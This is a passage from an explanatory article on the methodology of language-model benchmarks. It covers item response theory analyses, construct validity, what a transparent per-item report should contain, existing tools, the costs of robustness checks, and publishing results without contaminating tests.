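Land and Bikel also noted that a model that agrees with wrong keys unusually often may have learned the key itself. On one group of benchmarks, a model built to score other models' replies agreed with the flagged keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel couldn't tell whether the benchmarks had leaked into its training data or its developers had tuned it too closely to such tests.

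Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026 by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, uses the theory to study what benchmarks measure. It gives each model more than one ability:

p(correct) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)

An item with a large a₁ and a small a₂ depends mostly on the first ability. Ai2 fitted the method to the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was meant to measure. Two main abilities emerged, which the researchers identified as safety and general reasoning.

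Most benchmarks matched their stated purpose, but BBQ, which tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, matched reasoning much better than safety. One of its questions is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model has to keep track of who did what before any prejudice about age can affect its answer. A low BBQ score may therefore partly reflect poor reading.

The names of the abilities are an interpretation, however. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, found that a single ability could not explain the results, but the method could not identify the others. Ai2 acknowledges that another mix of benchmarks might produce different abilities, and that plain average scores predict how models will rank on new questions slightly better. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026)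 warn that AI results often differ from the exam data that the standard methods assume. An exam may have thousands of unrelated candidates, whereas many of the models in a panel of 100 are closely related.

### How often benchmarks show what they measure

The BBQ result concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences, with 29 experts reading the papers. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability in question, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

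The review covers all kinds of benchmark, and 18.5% of them use only multiple choice. The reviewers also had to make judgement calls, and on 46 papers that two people read, their agreement corrected for chance was 0.524. But disagreements of that size can't explain a finding as lopsided as the one on statistics, and the problem it identifies is among the easiest to fix.

### What a transparent report would contain

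The items listed below would let readers check this, which they can't do from a single accuracy figure. Apart from the data files, the list fits on a page.

| Part of the report | What to publish | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prompts | Instructions, solved examples, labels and layout | Run the same test again |
| Per-item outputs | Each reply, the order shown and the option chosen | Recalculate the scores and look for wrong keys |
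| Model version | Full version name, date, reasoning effort and sampling settings | Separate changes in the model from changes in the test |
| Answer-reading rule | The program or judge prompt, and the number of unreadable replies | See how much of the score depends on the reading |
| Confidence interval | The interval and how the tester calculated it | Judge whether a gap could be chance |
| Choices-only baseline | The same model's accuracy without the questions | See how much the options give away |
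| Flip rate | The share of items whose chosen content changes with the order, and the rate for repeated identical prompts | See how many answers are unstable |
| RStd | The spread in success across positions of the gold answer | See whether the model favours a position |

The rule for scoring unreadable replies can change a model's score by several points. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) excludes unreadable multiple-choice replies from the score. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) marks them wrong, and reports that they made up as much as 4.2% of one model's replies. The 2024 suite gave each one 0.25 points. Suppose a model answers 780 of 1,000 questions correctly and gives 42 unreadable replies. Its score would be 81.4%, 78.0% or 79.1% under these three rules, respectively.

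For a model that scores 80% on 1,000 items, the 95% confidence interval is about 2.5 points either way. Testers who use four rotations should average the four results for each item before calculating the interval. Treating the 4,000 related replies as independent could make the interval half as wide as it should be.

Per-item outputs also make comparisons between models more precise. Suppose model X scores 80% and model Y 78% on the same 1,000 items. From these totals alone, the 2-point gap has a margin of error of about 3.6 points. If the item records show that X alone was right on 50 items and Y alone on 30, the margin shrinks to about 1.8 points, because the 920 items that both models got right or both got wrong no longer add noise.

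### Which tools already record this

Existing software covers much of the list. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, complained that developers report MMLU scores inconsistently, which makes them hard to compare. Their leaderboard uses standardised prompts and publishes every raw prompt and prediction. Inspect AI, a library from the UK's AI Security Institute, organises a test into data, the system that answers and a scoring rule, and logs the runs. BenchMarker runs on Inspect AI, so its choices-only check can share a setup with an ordinary accuracy test. Land and Bikel note that Every Eval Ever, which collects results from different evaluations, accepts item-level records as well as totals.

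The level of detail in published results limits which analyses others can run. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* reports the results of 71 models on 13,868 MMLU questions, marked only as correct or incorrect. That is enough for item response theory, but not for repeating Yue and Vance's check, which requires the option each model chose.

For models that return token probabilities, *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) provides a browser tool that displays them to people who don't program. However, testers can calculate a flip rate or an RStd from their logs only if they have run the items in several orders.

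### The cost for 1,000 items

Running 1,000 items in four rotations takes 4,000 calls, and one choices-only run adds 1,000. An ordinary test already includes 1,000 of these 5,000 calls, because the original order is one of the four rotations.

If a full prompt has 150 tokens, a choices-only prompt has 100 and a reply has 5, the whole set uses 700,000 input tokens and 25,000 output tokens. At an illustrative price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the set costs $1.65, compared with $0.35 for the ordinary test.

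Reasoning models cost more because they write more. If each reply has 1,000 tokens, the 5,000 calls produce 5 million output tokens and cost about $51 in total, compared with about $10 for the ordinary test. Sending the original order a second time, to measure how often answers change by chance, adds about $10. These sums are small for a developer, but a researcher who tests 50 reasoning models on 14,000 items with the same design would pay about $36,000.

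Auditing the items themselves takes more calls. Checking BenchMarker's writing rules alone takes 19 judgements per item, or 19,000 for 1,000 items. Balepur and colleagues suggest using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, which costs about a quarter as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro, though its judgements agree slightly less with people's. A benchmark's makers need to audit the items only once per version, but the order and choices-only tests must be rerun for every model.

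### Publishing without leaking the test

Publishing per-item outputs raises the risk of contamination, because a single file may contain the questions, the options and the answer key. Reasoning traces can also leak the questions, though less obviously, because models often restate the question as they work.

Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items private and adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can search for to exclude a file from training. The string helps only if developers search for it and anyone who copies the items also copies the string. For private items, a tester can still publish an item number, the order of the options, the position chosen and whether the answer was correct, which is enough to recalculate accuracy, the flip rate and RStd.

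Keeping questions private makes wrong answer keys harder to find, though. Yue and Vance could check MMLU because anyone can read its questions. One compromise is to publish a random sample of the private questions in full, with their answer keys, and stop using that sample for scores. If reviewers found three wrong keys in a sample of 100, the error rate in the whole set would probably be between about 1% and 8.5%.
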